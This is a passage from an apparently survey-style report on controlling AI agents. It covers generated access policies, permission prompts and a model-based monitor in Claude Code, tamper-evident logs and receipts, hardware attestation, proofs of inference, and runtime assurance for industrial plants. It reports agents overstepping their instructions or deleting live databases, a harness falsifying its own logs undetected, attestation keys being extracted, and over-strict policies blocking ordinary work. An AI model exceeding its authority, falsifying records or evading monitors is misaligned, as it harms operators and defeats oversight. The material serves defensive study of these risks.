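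*Grounding* means deciding what the words in a policy refer to, such as which data is "sensitive" or which sites are "trusted". *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the system stores "band member" as a role attached to each user, members of any band can download it. Linking each album to its own band would limit downloads to her bandmates. No later check can detect the wrong choice, because they all use the same vocabulary.

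*Checkability* means restricting the natural-language sentences, the formal policies or both until comparing them is reliable enough to be useful. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* tells users to state who may do what and under which conditions, and suggests a dollar limit instead of "when the amount is reasonable". Another method translates each formal rule back into English and asks a model whether the original sentence states that rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that this method, combined with a few fixed checks, found 26 of 31 errors and sent 10.5 percent of sentences to a person for review.

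*Synthesis* means producing a policy with a limit on how far it can differ from the request, then updating the policy as the task changes. Current systems have measured error rates but no such limit.

### How accurate generated policies are

AWS has sold a service that turns English into Cedar policies for agents since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A language model drafts the policy. Ordinary software then checks that every tool the policy mentions exists, and looks for rules that allow everything, contradict one another or can never apply. For example, it would reject a rule for customers who are both gold and platinum members. AWS says these checks significantly improve accuracy but gives no figure.

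The checks can find faults within the policy, but they don't detect differences between the policy and what its author wanted. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says so and asks the document's owner to compare each rule with its source sentence. The tool also sets aside rules it cannot translate, such as a requirement to act in the customer's best financial interest. Another AWS tool, which generates permissions for cloud applications, favours working software over minimal permissions, and AWS tells users to review the results.

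AutoCedar has the best published measurements. It breaks a requirements document into small rules, and a person or a second model approves each one. It then uses these rules to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and which it must deny. A model writes the policy, and a solver either proves that the policy stays within those limits or returns a request for which it doesn't. Vatsa and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model to write the policy directly.

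| Test | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to a reference policy | 132 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| Requests that the generated vocabulary could express | 253 of 316 | 270 of 316 |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 109 of 253 | 268 of 270 |

AutoCedar is much more accurate, but 19 of its policies passed their own verification and were still wrong. Seventeen of these allowed requests that the reference policy denied. The solver worked correctly each time, and the error was in the limits the reviewer had approved. The 200 requirements were also clearer than most real documents, because a model had written them from precise specifications. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) likewise concludes that interpreting the input is harder than writing the policy code.

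Generated policies can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had three models write ActGov policies for AgentDyn without human review. Agents completed 28 to 53 percent of tasks, depending on which model wrote the policy, compared with 60 percent under the human-reviewed policy in the main test. At most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded under any of these policies, so a security score alone would not have revealed which ones were too strict.

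In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generated Cedar rules from an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs, and the generated policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record.

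Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence of better coverage but did not measure whether an agent could still do its work. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and obtain confirmation before any change. If the recorded agents had no chance to do either, the policy would have blocked even careful changes. The researchers warn that overly strict policies lead developers to turn protection off entirely.

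Noyan is more optimistic about writing a policy for each task. Companies gave people broad roles because nobody could issue new permissions for every job, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can determine the permissions when it assigns the task. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. The argument is good when the text contains enough information, but in Noyan's own test about a fifth of tasks lost a permission they needed. Vague requests also lead to excess permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which ten leading models chose tools and skills with substantially more privilege than they needed, and did worse when requests were incomplete.

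### Asking the user

If the request does not settle what the agent may do, the system can ask the user. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), opens a dialog whenever the task does not clearly cover a call, and never refuses a call by itself. Asking is sensible in principle because the user knows what the request meant, but it works only if the user reads the question.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allow certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

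Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code, but the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

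Auto Mode, the model-based monitor that Anthropic made the default for many users in August 2026, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with Auto Mode than under the previous default.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in Auto Mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

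Auto Mode is worse at determining whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise it to overwrite the branch's history.

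*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, concentrated on requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk uncertain. Auto Mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. It missed some of them because it lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check. A language model supplied the labels for this test. The current rate may be lower because Anthropic has since given the monitor more information.

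The difference between 89 percent caught and 81 percent missed suggests that replacing the human reviewer with a model does not remove the policy problem. A model can recognise an obviously destructive command, but it still has to guess what an unclear request allows. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that stating the permitted scope helps, so a written policy is useful even when a model enforces it.

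Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. They would probably do this better if the system asked them less often. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see and 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejected plans must reflect taste rather than safety, and Anthropic does not report whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan. Still, it is more realistic to expect people to review one plan and its permissions carefully than to expect the same care for a hundred commands.

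### Tasks that suit a written policy

A hand-written policy works when an engineer can list the permitted changes, their targets and their limits before the agent reads anything. *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a tool AWS built for such work, which checks each operation in a script against a Cedar policy. Its examples are reading logs, checking disk use and restarting a service. The table shows whether an engineer could write such a list for some possible tasks on critical systems.

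| Task | Policy an engineer could write beforehand |
|---|---|
| Restart the checkout service | This service only, at most twice an hour |
| Raise its memory limit | This setting only, up to a fixed maximum |
| Renew a website's security certificate | This domain only, from the usual issuer |
| Summarise a water plant's sensor history | Read stored data, with no connection to the controllers |
| Find the cause of an outage | Read selected logs and settings, but change nothing |
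| Repair an unknown fault | No complete list until someone knows the cause |
| Move a database to another provider | No complete list until the work is under way |

Operators can often split an open-ended task into parts that a written policy can cover. The checkout agent could investigate with read-only access and then request one specific change. The system can allow the change if it is on a list the company has already approved, which might include raising the memory limit. Otherwise an engineer decides. The engineer needs evidence beyond the agent's summary, because a planted log entry could have led the agent to the wrong repair.

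Some decisions will remain with the model. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation decisions, supports enforcing the denials that a program can check and training models to make the remaining decisions better. For those decisions, an operator of a critical system should grant only permissions whose misuse the operator could tolerate or undo.

### What would show that generated policies suffice

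A good test would start with real requests in employees' own words, including incomplete ones. Several engineers would independently write down what each request permits. Where they disagree, the system should ask the user, and it should lose marks for guessing even if one engineer agrees with its guess. The test should also include follow-up requests made after the agent has read hostile text, as in the GitLab example.

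Evaluators should count excess and missing permissions separately, as *FORTIS* (2026) does, because an average could hide a dangerous policy among many that are too strict. They should also plant errors in some policies to see whether reviewers find them.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the generated policy replaces. In an office where every agent has its user's full access, a policy that removes most of that access is an improvement even if it is sometimes too broad. An operator that wants to give agents new access to a critical system needs much stronger evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 policy in 1,000 grants a dangerous permission, evaluators would need to test about 3,000 policies and find no such error. AutoCedar granted excess permissions in 17 of 200. Not all of those errors would be dangerous, and an excess permission does no harm until an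 agent uses it, but the rate is far too high for an operator to apply such policies to a power grid without review.

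## What can an outsider verify about an agent's run?

A company that writes and enforces a good policy may still have to convince someone else that it did. Suppose the shop's bank wants to know what the checkout agent did last Tuesday. The bank doesn't control the agent's machine and has no reason to trust the shop's logs. It could ask for four kinds of evidence, though each would still require it to trust someone: attestation of the software that ran, signed records of where that software came from, a log that reveals any later changes to its entries, and a proof that a particular model produced a particular output.

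### What a signed quote proves

Attestation has three steps:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip or the processor takes a fingerprint of each piece of software and adds it to a running value. If $s_n$ is the $n$th piece, the value becomes $m_n = H(m_{n-1}, H(s_n))$, so changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the result. The final value is the *measurement*.
2. The bank sends a random number. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number together, which produces a *quote*. The random number stops the shop from sending an old quote.
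3. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with an expected value. It can calculate that value by building the published software itself, or get it from someone it trusts.

A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded the expected software, but the measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running harness or the harness loads an unmeasured skill.

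In cloud computing, the quote usually comes from a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps its data secret even from the machine's owner. Attacks from 2025 show that *AI Identity* (2026) goes too far when it describes remote attestation as proof that an agent runs unmodified code "in an uncompromised environment". In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech put a small device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign quotes, according to SecurityWeek. Someone with these keys can run an AI workload outside the protected environment and still produce a quote that looks genuine, including for Nvidia's GPUs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail cheap and simple, though the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. Two earlier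 attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, SecurityWeek reports. That is reasonable for customers who fear remote intruders or other tenants of the same cloud. It doesn't help a bank that distrusts the company housing the server, because that company has physical access and controls the kernel. The bank is better off if the shop rents the machine from a cloud provider, because the shop then can't install the device. In that case, the bank relies on the chip maker and the provider's physical security instead of on the shop.

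### Where the software and the model came from

An expected measurement is useful only if someone knows what it stands for. *Provenance* records provide that knowledge by tying a file to its sources. The open format in-toto defines a signed statement that identifies a file by its fingerprint and gives information about it, such as which build service made it from which source code. SLSA, a set of security levels for build systems, specifies what that statement must contain and how well the build service must protect it. Level 1 requires only that a build produce provenance. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key.

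The Cline case shows why the SLSA level matters. Users who accepted only releases with provenance from Cline's own build workflow would have rejected a version uploaded with a stolen token. But if an attacker had taken over the workflow, the malicious release would have carried genuine provenance. SLSA's third level forbids the suspected route of attack, which was through shared build files.

An agent has more parts than an ordinary program. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires matching identifiers for the model, the tool descriptions, the approval gate and the execution policy to support the claim that a deployed agent is the documented one. An operator could sign a statement listing all of these, but would need a new statement if the system prompt changed. Zhao notes that a NIST draft on AI documentation covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future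 work. The developer of a closed model can publish a fingerprint of the weights, but nobody outside the company can recompute it.

Provenance also says nothing about quality. A careful company can sign a harness with a serious flaw, and the signature will be valid.

### Eight actions in a Merkle tree

A hash chain reveals later edits, but checking one old entry means working through every entry after it. A *Merkle tree* makes this much cheaper. Suppose the checkout agent took eight actions:

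1. Read the error log
2. Checked the service's status
3. Read the configuration file
4. Raised the memory limit
5. Restarted the service
6. Made a test payment
7. Read the error log again
8. Posted an update

The log takes a fingerprint of each entry, $h_i = H(a_i)$. It then combines neighbours, so that $h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4)$, and combines those results in the same way until a single value, the *root*, remains. To prove that the log contains the restart, the shop gives the bank the entry $a_5$ and three fingerprints: $h_6$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The bank computes

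$$H\big(h_{1234},\ H(H(H(a_5),\ h_6),\ h_{78})\big)$$

and compares the result with the root. It doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which may contain customers' data. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs 20, or 640 bytes with the usual 32-byte fingerprints.

The bank must have received the root before the dispute, or from someone other than the shop. Otherwise the shop could edit an entry and rebuild the tree. It could also show one root to the bank and another to a regulator. Public *transparency logs*, which browsers use to detect wrongly issued website certificates, guard against this by having independent witnesses sign each root.

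*Mandato* (2026) proposes sealing batches of records in an agent's log with qualified timestamps, whose integrity EU law presumes. The timestamps apply only to records that somebody submitted, so they don't support the paper's claim that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator.

### The action nobody recorded

Suppose the agent also deleted a table of orders and the harness never recorded it. The tree would still have eight entries and the same root, and every proof would pass. Zhao states this as a short theorem. Suppose two possible histories leave identical logs, but the agent obeyed the policy in one and also took an unrecorded forbidden action in the other. Any method that reads only those logs, even if they are signed, must return the same result for both, so it can't establish that the agent obeyed.

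In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then added a hash chain to a real harness and made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, and the chain still verified in all 28.

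Some records were incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the coding harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a related reason, it lost material in 19 of 28 runs in one group, yet the records of those runs looked complete.

Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each. One model detected 49 percent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Another detected 85 percent but also flagged 42 percent of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37 percent of the altered copies.

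A ledger outside the harness did much better. It recorded both the traffic between the harness and the model and the actions taken on the surrounding system. By comparing the two accounts, Dai and colleagues detected 64 of 66 alterations in runs where they had fixed the rules in advance, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5 percent, which would mean 350 false alarms a day for a company with 10,000 runs a day. The runs were also short, at seven minutes or less.

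### Signatures from both sides

The researchers ran the outside ledger themselves. In a real dispute, the bank would want a second record from someone the shop does not control, and the services that the agent calls are well placed to provide one. An exchange could work like this:

1. The agent's harness signs a numbered request to restart the checkout service.
2. The cloud provider carries it out and signs a receipt that covers the request, the result and the number.
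3. Both sides keep the request and the receipt.

The shop can't later deny the request, and the provider can't invent one. If the shop hands over receipts 6 and 8, the bank can tell that receipt 7 is missing. The bank still has to ask the provider for the latest number, or the shop could drop receipts from the end unnoticed.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys about eight projects that issue receipts for agents' actions. In most of them, the signing key belongs to the agent's operator or to a gateway the operator runs. Signet is an exception because the tool's server signs its own responses. In Figuera's design, Sello, the service also encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it to a transparency log. The owner could discover a stolen token by finding receipts for calls their agent never made.

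Figuera acknowledges that receipts have gaps. A service may collude with the operator, and an agent gets no receipts if it avoids the services that issue them. When an agent deletes a file on its own machine, there is no second party to issue a receipt. Services currently have no reason to issue receipts, so the design depends on customers asking for them.

An operator can close some of these gaps by controlling credentials. In *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), only one component holds the credentials that can change anything, so an agent would have to get around that component to act outside the record. This is another case of complete mediation, and it gives outsiders good evidence only if they can verify that no other such credentials exist. The agent at PocketOS found a credential in an unrelated file.

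### Proving that a model produced a reply

None of this shows that the advertised model wrote the agent's tool calls. A provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model, or someone could tamper with the reply on its way to the customer. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the model's weights $W$ without revealing them. It then proves that

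$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $y$ is the reply, $x$ the prompt, $r$ the random seed and $F$ the exact calculation that the model performs.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication. To check that $AB = C$, a verifier can pick a random vector $v$ and test whether $A(Bv) = Cv$. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, this takes about $n^2$ steps, compared with $n^3$ for ordinary multiplication. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $q$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/q$. Proof systems use related random checks on every step of the calculation.

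Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a system that runs on one GPU. *Maverick* (2026) reports the time for a single FlashProve proof. The hardware differed between tests, so the table shows what is feasible but does not rank the systems.

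| System | Model | What it proved | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | Yes |

FlashProve is faster in batches. Solberg reports about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token window. But by default, each proof checks only the token that follows the window.

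Proving an inference with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. For an agent that makes 50 model calls of that length, the proofs would add $3.20 and 77 minutes of GPU time and fill about 6.6 GiB. That might be acceptable for one important change to a bank's systems, but not for routine work. The proofs also leak information about the model's weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal them, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

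Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because a proof needs an exact calculation. The most likely token in Sable's version matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. A company that wants proofs must therefore serve the integer version and accept some loss of accuracy. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that production services don't run integer versions, and proposes proving random samples of the ordinary calculation instead. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) similarly checks sampled layers and was tested on a 70-billion-parameter model, though in a single run.

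Sampling suits a customer who worries about a cheaper substitute, because the substitution makes most of the calculation wrong. It suits agents less well, because changing one word in a tool call can redirect it from the test database to the live one. Song says that small changes to the output may go undetected. With Song's default settings, a provider could alter just under half of the tokens and still pass, and stricter settings require more computation.

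### Running the model again

A simpler check is to run the same model on the same prompt and compare the replies. This takes about as much compute as the original run, or less, but it requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights and have only part of the prompt, so they can't run this check, though an auditor with confidential access could.

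A mismatch between the replies doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, while $1 + (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000)$ gives 1. A busy server groups requests into batches, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then change too.

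Providers can fix the order of every operation, or use integers, whose sum is the same in any order. Solberg's integer engine was as fast as a common 8-bit format when serving one request at a time, but generated tokens at only 79 percent of that format's speed when serving 32. Other methods accept small numerical differences, which makes their verdicts less certain.

An auditor who reruns an agent must feed it the recorded tool results, because calling the tools again would return different logs or delete something a second time. The rerun can therefore confirm the model's recorded outputs, but not that the recorded tool results are true. A proof of inference has the same limit, and Song says that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee the truth of tool outputs.

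### A deletion that passes every check

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to remove test orders from the shop's database. The agent's credential is valid for both the test and live databases. A configuration file gives the live database's address under a misleading name, and the agent deletes the live orders. The bank then asks for all the evidence.

| Evidence | What the bank confirms | Whom or what it relies on |
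|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The machine loaded the approved harness and gateway | The chip maker and whoever has physical access |
| Provenance | The harness, model and settings came from the named sources | The build service and the people who signed |
| Log with receipts | The agent sent the deletion and the database service carried it out | The database service and independent witnesses |
| Proof of inference | The committed model produced that command from that context | The proof system and the recorded context |

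The shop loses its orders even though every check passes, because the credential was too broad, as it was in several of the real deletions. None of the four methods tests whether it was wise to grant a permission.

The evidence would still save an investigator a lot of work. It would make a swapped model, a modified harness or a thief with a copied credential an unlikely cause. The recorded context would contain the misleading address and no planted instruction. Such a record is much better evidence than the agent's own later account.

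Better approval records could also have helped before the deletion. Zhao describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. One email was confirmed in the agent's chat window, but the firm's authorisation server has no record of permission for that recipient and attachment. If the server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. If the shop had also required permission for each specific action, an engineer would have had to approve the deletion of a named database, and the gateway would have refused to delete any other. The engineer could still have approved the wrong database, but would have seen its name first.

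### Who needs the evidence, and what the law requires

A company that runs its own agent on its own systems can usually rely on good internal logs. Outside evidence matters when the parties have different interests. A bank may need to know whether its supplier's agent followed the agreed policy, and an insurer may need to know who caused a loss. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in until OpenAI made the connection. Governments may eventually need proofs as well. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

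The clearest legal duty to keep agents' records is in the EU AI Act, whose *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let companies monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Organisations that use these systems have the same minimum under Article 26, according to Security Boulevard's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026).

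These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until August 2, 2028. Many agents will fall outside these duties. For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components, so an agent that helps control a water supply may qualify, but one that repairs an online shop's checkout probably does not.

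Article 12 also leaves open most of what the logs must contain. It lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't require a second record from anyone outside the operator's control. A company could comply with logs that its own harness writes, the kind that Dai and colleagues falsified without breaking the hash chain. Technical standards may fill this gap, but the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft in September 2026.

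### What adoption would show

Cloud providers already log the requests they receive, so signed receipts would be a modest addition. If large customers began to require receipts and providers issued them by default, that would be good evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost. A vendor's announcement that its logs are tamper-proof would be much weaker evidence, because tamper-proof logs can still omit actions.

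Zhao proposes a direct test in which evaluators would plant known violations in complete records, then delete entries, remove the second record or re-sign a shortened log. Auditors would then judge whether the operator had kept to its policy, broken it, or left too little evidence to tell. The test should count wrong accusations as well as missed violations, and measure how long each audit takes.

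Real disputes would provide the strongest evidence. If receipts often changed who paid for a loss, or revealed violations missing from the operator's own logs, critical systems should require them. Proofs of inference are harder to justify because they cost far more and address a narrower problem. They would be worth the money if investigators regularly found substituted models or altered replies, but every deployed agent in the incidents above could have done its damage while running the model its operator had chosen.

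## Can industrial safety methods bound an agent's actions?

When industrial engineers have to use a controller they cannot fully verify, they limit the damage it can do by giving a simpler, trusted system the power to take over. This is the original meaning of runtime assurance, and some researchers want to apply it to AI agents. It can bound an agent's actions without anyone having to predict them, but it depends on features of physical plants that cloud platforms and code hosting often lack.

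### How a plant differs from an office

A mistake in operational technology (OT) can injure people or destroy equipment, and restoring from a backup can't undo a chemical release. OT also has stricter timing requirements. Some protective equipment on a power grid has to act within a fraction of a second, while a language model often takes several seconds to choose a tool call.

Much of the equipment is also old and fragile. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. An agent that probes a network to find out what is on it, as OpenAI's agents did in June, could therefore stop a plant without sending a harmful command.

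Industrial plants commonly keep safety functions separate from ordinary control. A water tank's controller, for example, might open and close the inlet valve to keep the level near a target. A separate safety system with its own sensor shuts the inlet if the level gets too high, whatever the controller is doing.

Standard remedies from office computing can cause harm in industrial plants. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defence program that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained on a replica of a small industrial network. The program uses six counts of network traffic to decide whether to reset machines that an intruder may have reached, including the processes that run two water tanks. A reset renews the machine's credentials, but it can also interrupt the plant. The program is not a language-model agent, but an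 agent that restarts machines to fix them would pose the same problem. The KTH researchers leave operational safety to future work.

### What nine agencies advise

The main official guidance on AI in such plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries. It uses the *Purdue model*, which sorts a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process.

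| Level | What is there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control screens for one process or line | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows |

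The agencies observe that language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant, while other machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3. This is a description of common practice, so it does not rule out an agent at a lower level. The agencies are firmer about safety decisions, saying language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make them.

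They also advise operators to limit any AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. An agent that only receives data can't send a command or probe a controller, although someone could still plant text in the data to distort its advice.

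If an AI system does take part in control, the agencies want operators to decide in advance when the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. They warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills staff need for manual control, and that false alarms distract operators. Both problems weaken the human oversight on which much of their advice depends, and Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed how quickly attention can fade.

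The Purdue levels protect a process only if something guards the connections between them. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* on a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight attack scenarios, and reached an industrial control network from a compromised perimeter in just over 16 minutes. These were deliberate attacks, so they are little evidence of how a maintenance assistant would behave. But an operator should not assume that an agent that starts at level 4 will stay there.

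### Agents at power companies

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, uses several cooperating agents to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the agents check more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system with the grid operator, and gives no error rate. An earlier account of the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, also said that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory.

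*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a presentation published by the US energy regulator FERC, describes another agent, used for grid planning. The agent proposes remedies, runs simulations and writes reports for people to review. Neither system operates grid equipment.

A trial by Sandia National Laboratories went further, although Sandia does not describe its controller as a language-model agent. The AI coordinates batteries, solar panels and other devices to keep voltage steady. Sandia's engineers tested it in simulation, then in a laboratory with real grid hardware, and then at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. The laboratory tests showed how the controller handled late messages, which simulations can miss.

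In the field, voltage typically ran about 5 percent above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*. The team compared one day with the controller to one day without it. Weather and demand change from day to day, so this is weak evidence of how much the controller helped. If ordinary daily variation were as large as the improvement, the team would need roughly 17 days with the controller and 17 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

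### A tank with an untrusted controller

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, and later adapted it for aircraft and spacecraft. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, an untrusted, high-performance controller normally runs the process, while a trusted monitor watches and hands control to a simple, safe controller if the process nears an unsafe state.

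Suppose an agent controls the inlet valve of a tank whose level must stay below 10 m, and a monitor can override the agent and close the valve. The tank fills at up to 0.2 m a minute. The valve takes 5 minutes to close, and the engineers assume that water enters at the full rate until it has closed. The level could rise another metre after the monitor starts closing the valve, so the monitor must start before the level reaches 9 m.

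If the monitor checks the level only every 2 minutes, the water could be just below the threshold at one check and rise 0.4 m before the next. The monitor must then act at a lower level:

$$h = 10 - 0.2 \times (5 + 2) = 8.6 \text{ m}$$

The table shows the worst case for each threshold when checks are 2 minutes apart.

| Threshold | Level at a check that just passes | Level at the next check | Level when the valve has closed |
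|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m | 8.99 m | 9.39 m | 10.39 m |
| 8.6 m | 8.59 m | 8.99 m | 9.99 m |

A real design would leave a further margin for sensor errors. The drawback of this protection is that the agent can't use the top 1.4 m of the tank.

The calculation contains nothing about the agent, so no language model needs to be in the trusted computing base. Operators could in principle replace the agent without redoing the safety argument, which would be useful because AI companies release new models every few months.

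*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this independence. The tank example would lose it, for instance, if the engineers had taken the figure of 0.2 m a minute from watching an earlier agent instead of from the size of the pipes. A new agent might open a second inlet that the old one never used, and the tank would fill faster than the monitor allows for.

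The safe controller has to keep the water level between two limits, because shutting the inlet prevents an overflow but eventually lets the tank run dry if customers keep drawing water. It should not be another copy of the agent's model, because identical copies share the same faults. *GURU* notes that nuclear engineers guard against shared faults with diverse designs, and that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles.

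A circuit breaker on a power line is harder to protect this way because it opens almost instantly. A monitor has no time to step in, so the check has to come before the command. Grid operators already calculate whether the network would survive the loss of another line, and Khuhro describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which agents rerun this analysis on the actions they recommend. If an agent could send the command itself, a separate gate should do the calculation so that a misled agent cannot skip it.

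*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt Simplex and similar concepts to language-model agents. Adapting them is fairly simple for the tank, because the agent acts only by setting the position of a valve. It is much harder when an action's harm depends on what a document contains or who approved it.

### Rules for a medical evacuation

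Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested runtime checks on this kind of work. They simulated agents that do military staff work, including one that arranges medical evacuations and one that plans supply convoys. No armed force has fielded these agents. The rules for the evacuation agent include:

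- Casualty records may go only to approved medical systems, with authority for that particular casualty.
- A landing zone must be a set distance from known threats, unless terrain shields it.
- A launch needs recent clearance, and for an urgent casualty it must come within an hour of the report.
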